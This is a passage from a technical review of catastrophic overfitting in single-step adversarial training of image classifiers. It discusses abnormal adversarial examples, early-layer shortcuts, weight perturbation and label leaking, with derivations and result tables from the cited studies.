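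Which images a network trains on therefore affects whether it collapses, even without a planted pattern. But the gradient depends on both the image and the network. If $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability it assigns to that class, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y).$$

When the network is confident in the right answer, every $p_k$ in this sum is small, and the gradient usually is too. A large gradient can mean the image is hard to classify, the scores change steeply around it, or both. Huang and colleagues did not check whether the large-gradient images contain more fragile features, so the subsets may simply separate hard images from easy ones.

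Huang and colleagues describe the gradient length as "more like a property of training instances themselves". Two findings support this view. The gradients of the top, middle and bottom tenths of instances stayed fairly stable during training, and a ranking of instances from one network predicted collapses in others. Pan likewise found that a separately trained network partly reproduced the order in which images lost robustness.

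However, whether a collapse happens depends heavily on the network. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, RS-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 left a ResNet-18 with 48.99% accuracy under PGD-10 and a larger WideResNet with 0.01%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.40% and 0.00%. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-18 kept 26.48% and a ResNet-50 kept 1.08%. Both networks in each comparison were trained on the same images, so the data seem to influence which images are most at risk, while the architecture and training settings help determine whether the collapse occurs.

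The ranking also led to a remedy. Huang and colleagues gave each image its own step size,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $v_i$ is a running average of its squared gradient length and $\gamma$ and $c$ are constants. Images with large gradients get small steps. With random starts, this prevented the WideResNet collapse even though the average step was 10.8/255, larger than a fixed step of 8/255.

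They then combined these steps with ATTA's starting points. At 16/255, the ResNet-18 reached 31.39% accuracy under PGD-10, almost the same as with PGD training (31.42%), whereas accuracy with RS-FGSM training fell to zero. Training on unmodified images can therefore avoid collapse at the budget where filtering failed. The individual step sizes don't explain the whole result, because ATTA with a fixed step of 4/255 also avoided collapse and reached 26.66%.

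### Features that classes share

If a collapse on unmodified images resembles a planted one, the network should stop using some of the features that made it robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* looks for this loss in features that several classes share, such as wheels, which help identify both cars and trucks.

The measurement uses the network's last layer, which computes the score for class $i$ as a weighted sum of features, $\sum_j g_j(x)\,W_{ij}$. Each term shows how much feature $j$ contributes to the score. The researchers collect these terms into a list, called an attribution vector, and average it over the adversarially perturbed test images of class $i$ to get $A_i$. They compare two classes by the cosine between their vectors and add up the positive values:

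$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}, \qquad \text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0).$$

CAS stands for class attribution similarity. With ten classes, the sum has 90 terms, so CAS can range from 0 to 90. If the wheel feature contributes strongly to the scores for both cars and trucks, the two classes' vectors point in similar directions and CAS rises.

In fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the score increased between epoch 10 and the most robust checkpoint, then dropped to 2.1 after the collapse, an average of about 0.02 per pair of classes. For comparison, multi-step training at 8/255 gave the following values.

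| Checkpoint, multi-step training | CAS | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9 |
| Most robust | 25.6 | 47.8 |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5 |

The researchers attribute the late decline in multi-step training to the pressure to reduce the training loss further. A shared feature raises the score for the wrong class as well as the right one, so the network can lower its loss by relying more on features specific to one class. They propose that forgetting shared features is also a mechanism of catastrophic overfitting.

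The multi-step results suggest that this forgetting is not enough to cause catastrophic overfitting. The score fell by almost two thirds between the most robust checkpoint and the last, but robust accuracy fell by only about five points. Networks trained without an attack also have much lower scores than adversarially trained ones. Any network may therefore have a low score once training no longer makes it robust.

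The score could also exaggerate the loss of shared features because it uses perturbed images, which fool the network almost every time after a collapse. The attribution vectors describe features that the attack has already disrupted, so the score could fall even if the network still used shared features on clean images. Computing the score for a collapsed network on clean images as well would show how much of the drop comes from the attack.

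Timing would help show whether forgetting causes the collapse or results from it. If forgetting is the cause, the score should start to fall before FGSM loses its effect. A more direct test would be to preserve the shared features during FGSM training. In multi-step training, the researchers kept the score from falling much by replacing hard labels with a teacher network's predictions, which spread some probability over similar classes. If the same change kept the score high in FGSM training but the network still collapsed, forgetting could not be the cause.

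### Other changes to the data

No independent group seems to have repeated the planting experiment directly. The closest later work is *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), which studies how strongly a training update on one image affects the network's output on another. By this measure, FGSM-trained networks were similar to normally trained ones and very different from PGD-trained ones. The study concludes that a collapsed network relies only on some non-robust features, but calls the root cause unclear. It assumes that the one-step attack creates a shortcut in the training images. Zhao and colleagues similarly blame over-reliance on features that act like triggers. On either view, the fragile feature does not have to be in the image before the attack.

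Other attempts to prevent collapse have changed the training images without identifying a harmful feature. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) augments the training data using the frequency content of adversarial images. A WideResNet trained with FGSM on these images stayed robust, while networks trained with random cropping or horizontal flipping collapsed. This again links collapse to the frequency content of the data, although this method adds variation rather than filtering anything out.

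*Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) hides some of each image's pixels when generating the FGSM example. Hiding only 10% or 20% of them delayed catastrophic overfitting until nearly the end of training. Keeping the same mask for an image throughout training also helped, so the benefit doesn't require a new random mask each time. Because the mask affects the attack as well as the image, these results aren't clear evidence that the hidden pixels contained a harmful feature.

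Researchers can also cause a collapse without changing the data. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) compares a network's internal activations on clean and adversarial images and adds a term to the training loss that controls the difference between them. Depending on the term, the researchers could induce a collapse or reduce it. A planted feature is therefore only one way to trigger catastrophic overfitting, and its success doesn't show that every collapse starts in the data.

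## Abnormal adversarial examples and early-layer shortcuts

If a collapse can start without any change to the images, something in the training process may be enough to distort the decision boundary. Kim and colleagues described the distorted boundary but not how it forms. In 2023, a group at the University of Sydney attributed the distortion to a small number of training examples on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, and in 2024 to large weights in the network's early layers.

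### When the attack lowers the loss

A training attack is supposed to raise the loss. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, found that the one-step attack sometimes lowers it instead. Let $\delta$ be the step of size $\alpha$ that RS-FGSM takes from its random starting point $\eta$. The result is an abnormal adversarial example if

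$$\ell(x+\eta, y;\theta) > \ell(x+\eta+\delta, y;\theta),$$

and a normal one otherwise. For example, suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 60% before the step and 80% after it. The usual cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, then falls from 0.51 to 0.22, so the example is abnormal.

Whether an adversarial example is abnormal depends on how the loss changes, not on whether the network classifies the example correctly. If the attack raises the probability of the correct class from 10% to 20%, the example is abnormal even though the network probably still misclassifies it. The distortion measure of Kim and colleagues instead counts images that a shorter step can cause the network to misclassify.

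Vivek and Babu had already noticed one-step attacks losing their effect in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020), where they trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training attack grew more effective at first but then quickly weakened, leaving the network without useful adversarial examples to train on. They didn't report this failure when training with multi-step attacks.

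Lin and colleagues studied the change during a collapse on CIFAR-10 by training a PreActResNet-18 with RS-FGSM at a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 20/255. A few abnormal examples already existed in the early epochs, while the network was still robust. The collapse came in epoch 9. The table shows how much three measurements grew from their values before the collapse.

| Measurement on abnormal examples | At the onset (epoch 9) | Just afterwards |
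|---|---|---|
| Number of abnormal examples | 19 times | 66 times |
| Average fall in loss caused by the attack | 17 times | 43 times |
| Average change in the network's class scores | 13 times | 62 times |

Within epoch 9, accuracy under PGD dropped from its peak to nearly zero in 18 training iterations, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. This is faster than the 75 batches Pan measured, but Pan used half the budget and no random start.

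### The proposed vicious circle

Lin and colleagues attribute the speed of the collapse to a feedback loop. A slightly distorted network produces a few abnormal examples. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them, and the cycle repeats until almost no robustness is left.

The loop is plausible because an update on an abnormal example lowers the loss at the end of the attack step, where the loss is already lower than at the start. The update does not directly reduce any higher loss in between. Teymourian and colleagues describe the process the same way, and add that training on normal examples can help a distorted network recover.

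Lin and colleagues' best evidence about the order of events is how much the attack changed the class scores. Before the collapse, it changed the scores of normal and abnormal examples by similar amounts. The change grew sharply in epoch 9 for abnormal examples and in epoch 10 for normal ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that the abnormal examples are the main source of the distortion.

The delay is weaker evidence than it looks because the two groups do not contain the same images throughout. Once an image's scores start to swing under attack, its loss is more likely to fall, which would move the image into the abnormal group. The normal group's average could stay low because the most affected images keep leaving it. Tracking a fixed set of images would avoid this problem. Measuring at every iteration would also help, since the collapse takes only a small part of an epoch.

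A more direct test was to leave the abnormal examples out of training. This delayed the network's collapse but didn't prevent it. Because the omitted examples weren't replaced with more effective ones, the delay suggests that training on abnormal examples does some harm. But the loop can't be the whole cause if the network also collapses without it. Lin and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that a distorted network generates the abnormal examples in the first place, and that leaving them out doesn't make the network smoother.

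Abnormal examples alone are not enough to cause a collapse. Lin and colleagues also found some during multi-step training, and the models trained that way stayed robust in the same experiments.

### The link to curvature

A short calculation, which Lin and colleagues do not make, shows that an abnormal example always requires curvature. Let $g$ be the loss gradient at the starting point $x+\eta$, $p$ its sign, and $H$ the Hessian at that point. A step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss by

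$$\ell(x+\eta+\alpha p) - \ell(x+\eta) = \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\alpha^2\,p^\top H p + r,$$

where $r$ stands for the higher-order terms. The first term multiplies each gradient value by its own sign and adds up the results, so it is never negative. The loss can fall only if the other terms are negative and outweigh it. When $r$ is small, the example is therefore abnormal if

$$p^\top H p < -\frac{2\|g\|_1}{\alpha}.$$

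In the earlier margin example, the two terms are $6$ and $-6.5$, so that image would be abnormal. Clipping the perturbation to the budget doesn't change the argument, because clipping can shorten a pixel's move but can't reverse it. The argument also works for piecewise linear networks. The slope along the attack step is never negative at the start, so the loss can end up lower only if the slope turns negative partway through the step.

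When the loss along the step is a downward-curving parabola, it peaks at the step size that Teymourian and colleagues call $\alpha^*$ and returns to its starting value at $2\alpha^*$. An adversarial example is abnormal when the attack's step size is larger than $2\alpha^*$. At the same curvature, larger steps make this more likely because the second-order term grows faster than the first-order term.

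This also makes the number of abnormal examples a late warning of collapse. For an example to be abnormal on the same parabola, the slope at the end of the step must be negative and steeper than the slope at the start. Gradients at nearby points can become misaligned well before that happens. In the CIFAR-10 run where Teymourian and colleagues saw gradient alignment fall early, the share of abnormal examples changed only later.

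The calculation weakens another piece of evidence for the vicious circle. Lin and colleagues plotted the loss surface in epoch 8, just before the collapse, and found it less linear around abnormal examples than around normal ones. They take this as evidence that distortion produces abnormal examples. But the loss must be non-linear wherever the attack lowers it, so some difference between the plots is unavoidable.

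A few abnormal examples can appear even when a network is not badly distorted. If the loss around an image is almost flat, $\|g\|_1$ is tiny, and even slight curvature can make the attack lower the loss. This could explain why some abnormal examples appear during multi-step training, but testing it would require measuring their gradients.

The condition differs from having a large top eigenvalue, the measure of curvature that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose $g = (1,1)$ and $\alpha = 1$, so the attack moves along $(1,1)$ and the first-order rise is 2. Let the Hessian have an eigenvalue of 100 along $(1,-1)$, at right angles to the attack, and an eigenvalue $\kappa$ along $(1,1)$. The second-order term is then $\kappa$. The loss rises by 1 if $\kappa = -1$ and falls by 3 if $\kappa = -5$, although the largest eigenvalue is 100 in both cases.

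Only curvature along the attack direction matters here, and it has to be negative. Strong positive curvature along that direction would make the one-step attack more effective. Abnormal examples are therefore a more specific sign of a failing one-step attack than the largest eigenvalue is. On their own, though, they do not explain why the loss curves downwards in that direction.

### Penalising abnormal examples

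Lin and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss. It has three parts: the number of abnormal examples, the fall in their loss, and the change in their class scores. Suppose that $n$ of the $m$ examples in a batch are abnormal. The average fall in loss among the abnormal examples is

$$A = \frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{abnormal}} \big[\ell(x_i+\eta, y_i) - \ell(x_i+\eta+\delta, y_i)\big].$$

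The average change in scores is

$$B_{\text{abn}} = \frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{abnormal}} \big\|z(x_i+\eta+\delta) - z(x_i+\eta)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of class scores, and $B_{\text{norm}}$ is the same average over the normal examples. The full penalty is

$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2 A + \lambda_3\max(B_{\text{abn}} - B_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big).$$

The penalty on scores applies only when abnormal examples change more than normal ones. The count $n$ scales the other two parts, so the penalty is weak during stable training and strong when catastrophic overfitting begins. The count itself has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same.

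The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. It also gives the training time per epoch.

| Training method | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) | 32/255 (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.0 |
| RS-FGSM with the penalty | 46.14 | 23.87 | 10.62 | 11.2 |
| N-FGSM | 47.91 | 27.14 | 8.30 | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM with the penalty | 48.31 | 28.20 | 12.97 | 11.2 |
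| PGD, 2 steps | 45.27 | 24.32 | 11.24 | 16.4 |
| PGD, 10 steps (20 at 32/255) | 50.67 | 29.34 | 16.10 | 59.1 |

The penalty prevented collapse at every budget and added less than 2% to the training time. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack, but the penalty still raised it from 0.00% to 17.03% for RS-FGSM at 16/255. For plain FGSM at 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 46.66%. Kim and colleagues' method, which tests points along the attack direction, kept only 1.88% accuracy at 16/255 in the results that Lin and colleagues quote.

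When N-FGSM doesn't collapse, adding the penalty improves N-FGSM's accuracy only slightly, by less than half a point at 8/255 and about one point at 16/255.

#### Which part prevents the collapse

Lin and colleagues tested the three parts separately and in combination, using RS-FGSM at 16/255.

| Parts of the penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 75.14 | 0.00 |
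| Fall in loss only | 77.22 | 0.00 |
| Change in scores only | 13.61 | 9.77 |
| Number and fall in loss | 76.19 | 0.00 |
| Number and change in scores | 56.65 | 23.29 |
| Fall in loss and change in scores | 16.68 | 12.56 |
| All three | 64.56 | 23.87 |

These results fit poorly with the idea that abnormal examples cause the collapse. An example is abnormal if its loss falls, yet penalising that fall did not prevent the collapse, even in combination with the number of abnormal examples. Limiting the change in class scores did prevent it. Without the number to scale it, this term kept the network from learning much, but the two together came within a percentage point of the full penalty's robust accuracy.

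The penalty may therefore work mainly by keeping the network's outputs smooth. But a general smoothness penalty was not enough. Lin and colleagues also tried one-step versions of TRADES and of adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences in class scores on every image. With RS-FGSM at 16/255, both ended with accuracy at or very near 0% under PGD. The penalty seems to need to be applied to the right examples or increased at the right moment. Lin and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, but one could do so by applying the same penalty to all images and increasing it when another warning sign appears, such as falling gradient alignment.

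#### Results with other settings

The strength of the penalty needs careful tuning. Lin and colleagues chose different values of $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ for each budget, dataset and starting method. For RS-FGSM at 16/255, they used $\lambda_3 = 3.25$; the network collapsed when $\lambda_3$ was 2.25.

Other groups found smaller benefits, or none. Pan and Yao added the penalty to N-FGSM in their benchmark and measured 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.77% for N-FGSM alone. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered accuracy from 24.86% to 22.74%. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan reports a mean of 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, compared with a stable 18.79% for N-FGSM. A spread this large suggests that at least one run collapsed.

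Teymourian and colleagues tested the penalty with a single configuration across datasets. On ImageNet-100, it reached 17.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM. On the tissue images of PathMNIST, it reached 1.89%, almost the same as N-FGSM. Suppressing abnormal examples can prevent a collapse, but the same penalty may not work in every setting.

### Changes in the early layers

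Lin, Yu and colleagues in the Sydney group next examined whether some layers change before others during a collapse (*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, 2024). They again trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RS-FGSM at 16/255. At three stages of training, they randomly perturbed the weights of layer 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17 and plotted how the loss changed.

At peak robustness, the loss changed little in all five cases, and the early layers were more stable than the late ones. When robustness began to fall, the loss first became sensitive to changes in the early layers. After the collapse, the early layers were the most sensitive, while the late ones had changed much less.

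These plots show how the loss responds to changes in weights, whereas an adversarial attack changes the image. The two are related in the first layer. If that layer has weights $W$, changing the image $x$ by $\delta$ changes the layer's output by $W\delta$, and changing the weights by $\nu$ changes the output by $\nu x$. In both cases, later layers process the disturbance. If they amplify it, the first layer will look sensitive even if its own weights are not the cause. The plots can therefore show where a disturbance has a large effect, but not which layer causes the effect.

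Lin and colleagues found more specific evidence in the singular values of each convolutional layer's weights, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Before the collapse, the values were fairly even in all layers. Afterwards they were more spread out, especially in the early layers, where the largest had nearly tripled. The early layers had begun to respond much more strongly to a few patterns than to the rest.

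Lin and colleagues call the result a pseudo-robust shortcut. They propose that a few large weights in the early layers let the network resist the one-step attack without becoming robust in general. The network then relies on this shortcut and stops learning the features that would protect it from stronger attacks.

### Removing weights from a collapsed network

To test the proposal, Lin and colleagues removed weights from layers 1 to 5 of a network that had already collapsed. Removing small weights barely changed accuracy under FGSM or PGD. Removing random weights gradually lowered accuracy under FGSM from 26% to 6%, while accuracy under PGD rose slightly. The effect was strongest for large weights. Removing 10% of them cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. The same removals had less effect in layers 14 to 17.

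The drop of 22 points shows that the network's accuracy under FGSM depended on those weights. It doesn't show that they formed a special shortcut, since removing large weights can damage a network in many ways. A useful control would be to remove the same share of large weights from a network without catastrophic overfitting. If its accuracy under FGSM fell by a similar amount, the 22-point drop would be weak evidence about catastrophic overfitting.

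Layer size may also confound the comparison with late layers. In this type of network, the late layers have eight times as many channels as the early ones and far more weights, so removing some of their weights may do less harm.

The recovery to 2.65% is too small to show that the shortcut was hiding real robustness. A network that always gives the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. Damage that makes a collapsed network's answers depend less on the image could therefore raise its accuracy under PGD above zero. This would also explain why removing random weights helped slightly.

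Lin and colleagues found that removing more of the large weights increased PGD accuracy and made FGSM and PGD accuracy similar again. But a network whose predictions depended less and less on the image would show the same trend. Measuring clean accuracy after each removal would help distinguish recovered robustness from general damage to the network.

Restoring weights is a cleaner test than deleting them, because the replacements come from a network that worked. Pan did this with two checkpoints from plain FGSM training at 8/255, one saved just before a collapse and one just after. Eight large groups of weights, all in the later half of the network, accounted for 58% of the total squared change in the weights. Pan reset the 20% of groups that had changed most to their values before the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, about a quarter of the way back to the pre-collapse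 checkpoint's 40.9%. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen groups lowered it to 1.0%.

Pan concludes that the damage is spread through the network, which doesn't directly contradict the early-layer account. Later layers have many more weights, so their total change can be large even if each weight moves a little, and a small change near the input can have a large effect. Pan also used a smaller budget and a slightly different network. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious experiment of resetting only the early layers of a collapsed network and measuring how much robustness returns.

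Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compared networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data that contained a misleading cue. The effect was distributed over the whole network. Shallow layers mainly encoded the cue, while deeper layers mainly forgot the features that were useful on clean data. Tsoy didn't study catastrophic overfitting, but if a collapse works similarly, the early layers could contain the shortcut while much of the lost information disappears in deeper layers.

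Even a large recovery would show only that a collapsed network depends on certain weights, not that those weights started the collapse. Testing whether they started it requires interfering with them during training. Zhao and colleagues discourage outlying weights as part of a repair inspired by research on backdoors, and the Sydney group perturbs the weights at every update.

### Layer-aware weight perturbation

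Lin and colleagues call their method layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation. It changes the weights as well as the images to raise the loss. One backward pass supplies the gradients for both. In layer $l$, the change to the weights is

$$\nu_l = \lambda_l\,\|w_l\|_2\,\frac{\nabla_{w_l}\ell}{\|\nabla_{w_l}\ell\|_2}.$$

The factor $\lambda_l$ sets the size of the change as a fraction of the length of the layer's weights. It shrinks from the first layer to the last:

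$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1 - \Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the change, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly that strength declines with depth. Lin and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.3$, which concentrates the change near the input. In a 17-layer network, the change is about 35% as strong in the second layer as in the first, about 16% as strong in the fifth, and less than 1% as strong in the last.

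Training then runs the perturbed images through the network with the perturbed weights and applies an ordinary update to those weights. The weight perturbation stays in place, so successive perturbations can accumulate. Lin and colleagues intend this to stop the network from settling into a stable shortcut.

The method prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.00% to 15.17% for plain FGSM, from 0.00% to 15.69% for RS-FGSM, and from 18.58% to 19.55% for N-FGSM. PGD-10 training reached 21.98%. An epoch took 11.8 seconds, about 7% longer than with FGSM. As with the 2023 penalty, Lin and colleagues tuned the strength for each budget and starting method. For RS-FGSM, $\beta$ ranged from 0.002 at 8/255 to 0.3 at 32/255.

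Lin and colleagues found that the weight perturbation also helps a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The transformer was less prone to collapse than convolutional networks and stayed robust under plain FGSM training at 8/255 and 12/255. At 16/255 it collapsed, and the weight perturbation raised its accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 11.79%.

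Whether these results support the shortcut explanation depends on which part of the method prevents the collapse. Lin and colleagues compared several versions of the method on CIFAR-10, starting from RS-FGSM at 16/255.

| Change to the weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-aware method | 64.83 | 15.69 |
| Layer-aware, with an extra backward pass | 59.09 | 15.72 |
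| Random instead of gradient-based | 53.87 | 11.22 |
| Limit on each weight instead of total length | 20.38 | 13.67 |
| Not layer-aware, but accumulating | 30.00 | 12.53 |
| Original weight perturbation, not accumulating | 88.47 | 0.00 |

Every version that let the changes accumulate avoided the collapse, including the one that ignored the differences between layers. Focusing on the early layers mainly improved accuracy, especially on clean images, so these results are only weak evidence that the early layers cause the collapse.

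The random version is also evidence against a narrow reading of the shortcut account, because it prevented the collapse without using the loss gradient to find the weights that the network depended on. Constantly disturbing the weights may be enough to keep the network away from solutions that work only for very precise weight values. The group's results suggest that such a solution can extend beyond the first layer, because disturbing only that layer did not prevent the collapse.

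## Perturbations that reveal the label

FGSM computes each training perturbation from the image's true label, so a network might learn to infer the label from the perturbation and rely less on the image itself. This shortcut would be like the one the Sydney group proposed, except that the attack would supply the pattern it uses.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noticed this effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, before catastrophic overfitting had a name. They trained Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet with batches that were half clean and half FGSM-perturbed. The network classified 76.6% of clean validation images correctly, but 88.7% of the same images after an FGSM attack at 8/255. They called this effect label leaking, and defined a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but wrongly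 when the attack doesn't.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a one-step attack changes images so simply and predictably that a network can learn to recognise the change. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks and with a one-step attack that doesn't need the true label because it moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. With that one-step attack in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on perturbed ones.

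A single pixel is enough to show how leaking could work. Suppose there are two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and a positive score means class $+1$. One pixel is 0 in every clean image, so it contains no information about the photograph. Its value $t$ adds the following amount to the score:

$$h(t) = t - \frac{2t^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $t = 0$ the slope is 1, so FGSM moves the pixel of a $+1$ image to $-\varepsilon$ to lower the score. But $h(-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon$, so the score rises. For a $-1$ image, FGSM moves the pixel to $+\varepsilon$, where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon$, and the score falls. In both cases the attack moves the score towards the correct label. A half-size step still moves it towards the wrong label, since $h(-\varepsilon/2) = -\varepsilon/4$ for a $+1$ image.

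If the 2 in the formula were a 1, $h$ would be zero at both $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. FGSM would be just as unsuccessful, but the perturbation wouldn't help the network. High accuracy under FGSM doesn't show which of these two states a collapsed network is in.

Accuracy under FGSM that is well above clean accuracy points to leaking, because a merely harmless perturbation can't correct wrong answers. Kim and colleagues saw such a gap, and a larger one appears in the work of He and colleagues, whose collapsed ResNet-18 scored 75.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 99.3% under FGSM at 8/255. The gap doesn't always appear. In the RS-FGSM runs of Zhao and colleagues at 16/255, a collapsed ResNet-18 scored lower under FGSM than on clean images for CIFAR-10 (76.62% against 80.80%) but higher for CIFAR-100 (47.41% against 39.40%).

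### Attacking with a random label

He et al. tested directly whether a collapsed network uses the label information in the perturbation. They call this "self-fitting" because the attack generates that information from the network's own weights, and the network then fits it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and no weight decay, which made the collapse easy to reproduce. The network collapsed in epoch 23 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and in epoch 10 at 16/255.

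They then gave each image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation from that label:

$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x, y_{\text{random}};\theta).$$

The test measures how often the network's answer matches the random label. If the perturbation had no effect, the match rate would be about 10%. A working attack pushes the network away from that label, so the rate should be lower. At 16/255 the rate exceeded 90%, and at 8/255 it reached about 40%.

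This is the best evidence that collapsed networks do more than make FGSM harmless. The photograph can't explain the matches, because the random label is unrelated to it. But the match rates differ a lot between the two budgets. If the network's prediction follows the perturbation for a share $q$ of images and is otherwise unrelated to the random label, the expected match rate is $q + (1-q)/10$. A rate of 90% means that $q$ is about 0.89, while 40% means that $q$ is only about a third, so at 8/255 the prediction still seems to follow the photograph for most images when the two conflict.

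He and colleagues also attacked one image using each of the ten classes as its label, gradually increasing the step size. In a network trained at 16/255, small steps fooled the network, which matches the distorted boundaries that Kim and colleagues described. Steps close to the full budget instead raised the probability of whichever class was used to compute the perturbation. The pixel example behaves the same way.

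The timing gives less support to the idea that self-fitting causes the collapse. Accuracy under PGD fell suddenly, whereas the match rate rose gradually as training continued after the collapse. He and colleagues suggest that self-fitting could be a primary cause, but their measurements, taken once per epoch, are also consistent with a network that first escapes the attack and only later learns to exploit it.

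### Channels that respond to the attack

He and colleagues next looked for the part of the network that detects the perturbation. They measured how much each of the 64 channels in the first layer varied over FGSM-perturbed training images, then removed the channel with the highest variance. In the network that had collapsed at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. In a checkpoint from before the collapse, the same operation lowered accuracy under FGSM by 2.6 points.

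That comparison provides a control that the Sydney group's weight-removal experiment lacked. The comparison is less clear-cut on a WideResNet, whose first layer has only 16 channels. Removing one channel after the collapse lowered accuracy by 92.4 points under FGSM and 10.4 points on clean images, while removing one from a healthy WideResNet lowered it by between 16 and 20 points on every measure.

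The pruning result shows that one channel was essential to the high FGSM accuracy, but it does not show that the channel encoded the label. The channel could also have made FGSM fail by dominating the gradient, so that the perturbation mainly targeted that channel. FGSM would then succeed again after pruning because the remaining network is as fragile as an ordinary one. Testing the pruned network on perturbations computed before pruning would help separate the two explanations.

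*Catastrophic Overfitting* took a similar approach, but with attacks meant to fool the network. The researchers compared each channel's activations on clean and perturbed images and found large differences in only a few channels, which were the same across images. They then computed perturbations against the whole network and tested them on a copy with those channels set to zero. The copy classified the perturbed images much better than the whole network did, and clean images only slightly worse. The attacks had therefore left much of the information in the original images intact. Zeroing the same number of channels chosen by variance, as He and colleagues had done, lowered clean accuracy more.

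The researchers also tried to suppress collapse during training by penalising differences between the activations for the FGSM-perturbed image and those for its random starting point. They applied the penalty at five places in a ResNet-18, with perturbation budgets of 12/255 for training and 16/255 for testing. At one place, a strong enough penalty prevented the collapse, and the network reached 74.08% accuracy on clean images and 29.65% under 50-step PGD. At the other four, the network collapsed or failed to train at every strength they tried.

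They tried to induce a collapse at a budget of 8/255, where their baseline stayed stable. They chose the 10% of channels with the largest activation differences and added a term that made those differences larger, while requiring the rest of the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. This made the network collapse. Using 1% of channels had no effect, and using 20% kept the network from training properly.

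So a strong response to the attack in a few channels can cause a collapse. But because the added term directly induces this response, the result doesn't show that the response precedes collapse in ordinary training. The term also rewards any large difference in activations, whether or not it depends on the label.

Random noise easily disrupts attacks on these collapsed networks. When the researchers added uniform random noise of up to 16/255 to the test images, a network trained at 16/255 reached 43.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.45% on clean images. They therefore describe collapse as a possible advantage. But an attacker who knows about the noise could optimise the perturbation over many random draws, so the 43.53% figure is weak evidence of robustness.

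### Label information that transfers

In the pixel example, the same change reveals the same label in every image. A real perturbation could instead reveal the label only when added to the image it was computed on. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) found that some of the label information does transfer between images. After a collapse, a perturbation computed on one image can make the model more likely to assign the intended label to other images.

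One of the source images was uniform grey, with nothing to recognise. The researchers computed an FGSM perturbation on it for each class and added these perturbations to CIFAR-10 images. At 16/255, the model predicted the perturbation's class in 44% of cases on average, but with a standard deviation of 27 points over five runs. At 8/255, it did so in 10.5% of cases, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

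PGD accuracy collapsed in all of these runs, so a collapse doesn't require label information that transfers from a grey image. At 8/255, the one-third of answers that followed the perturbation in He and colleagues' test probably depended on patterns specific to each image.

The proposed remedy makes the transferable part unreliable by adding the grey-image pattern for the true class to the training image or subtracting it, with equal probability, before computing the FGSM step. It also softens the training labels and penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images. With a ResNet-18 at 16/255, the method reached 25.22% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.50% for N-FGSM and 0.00% for RS-FGSM. The label softening and the penalty could prevent a collapse by themselves, so the score is weak evidence about the role of label information.

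The researchers suggest that transferable label information also explains why varied starting points help. However, when He et al. started each FGSM step from a seven-step PGD perturbation at 16/255, the network still collapsed, although it sometimes recovered temporarily.

### Backdoors and unlearnable data

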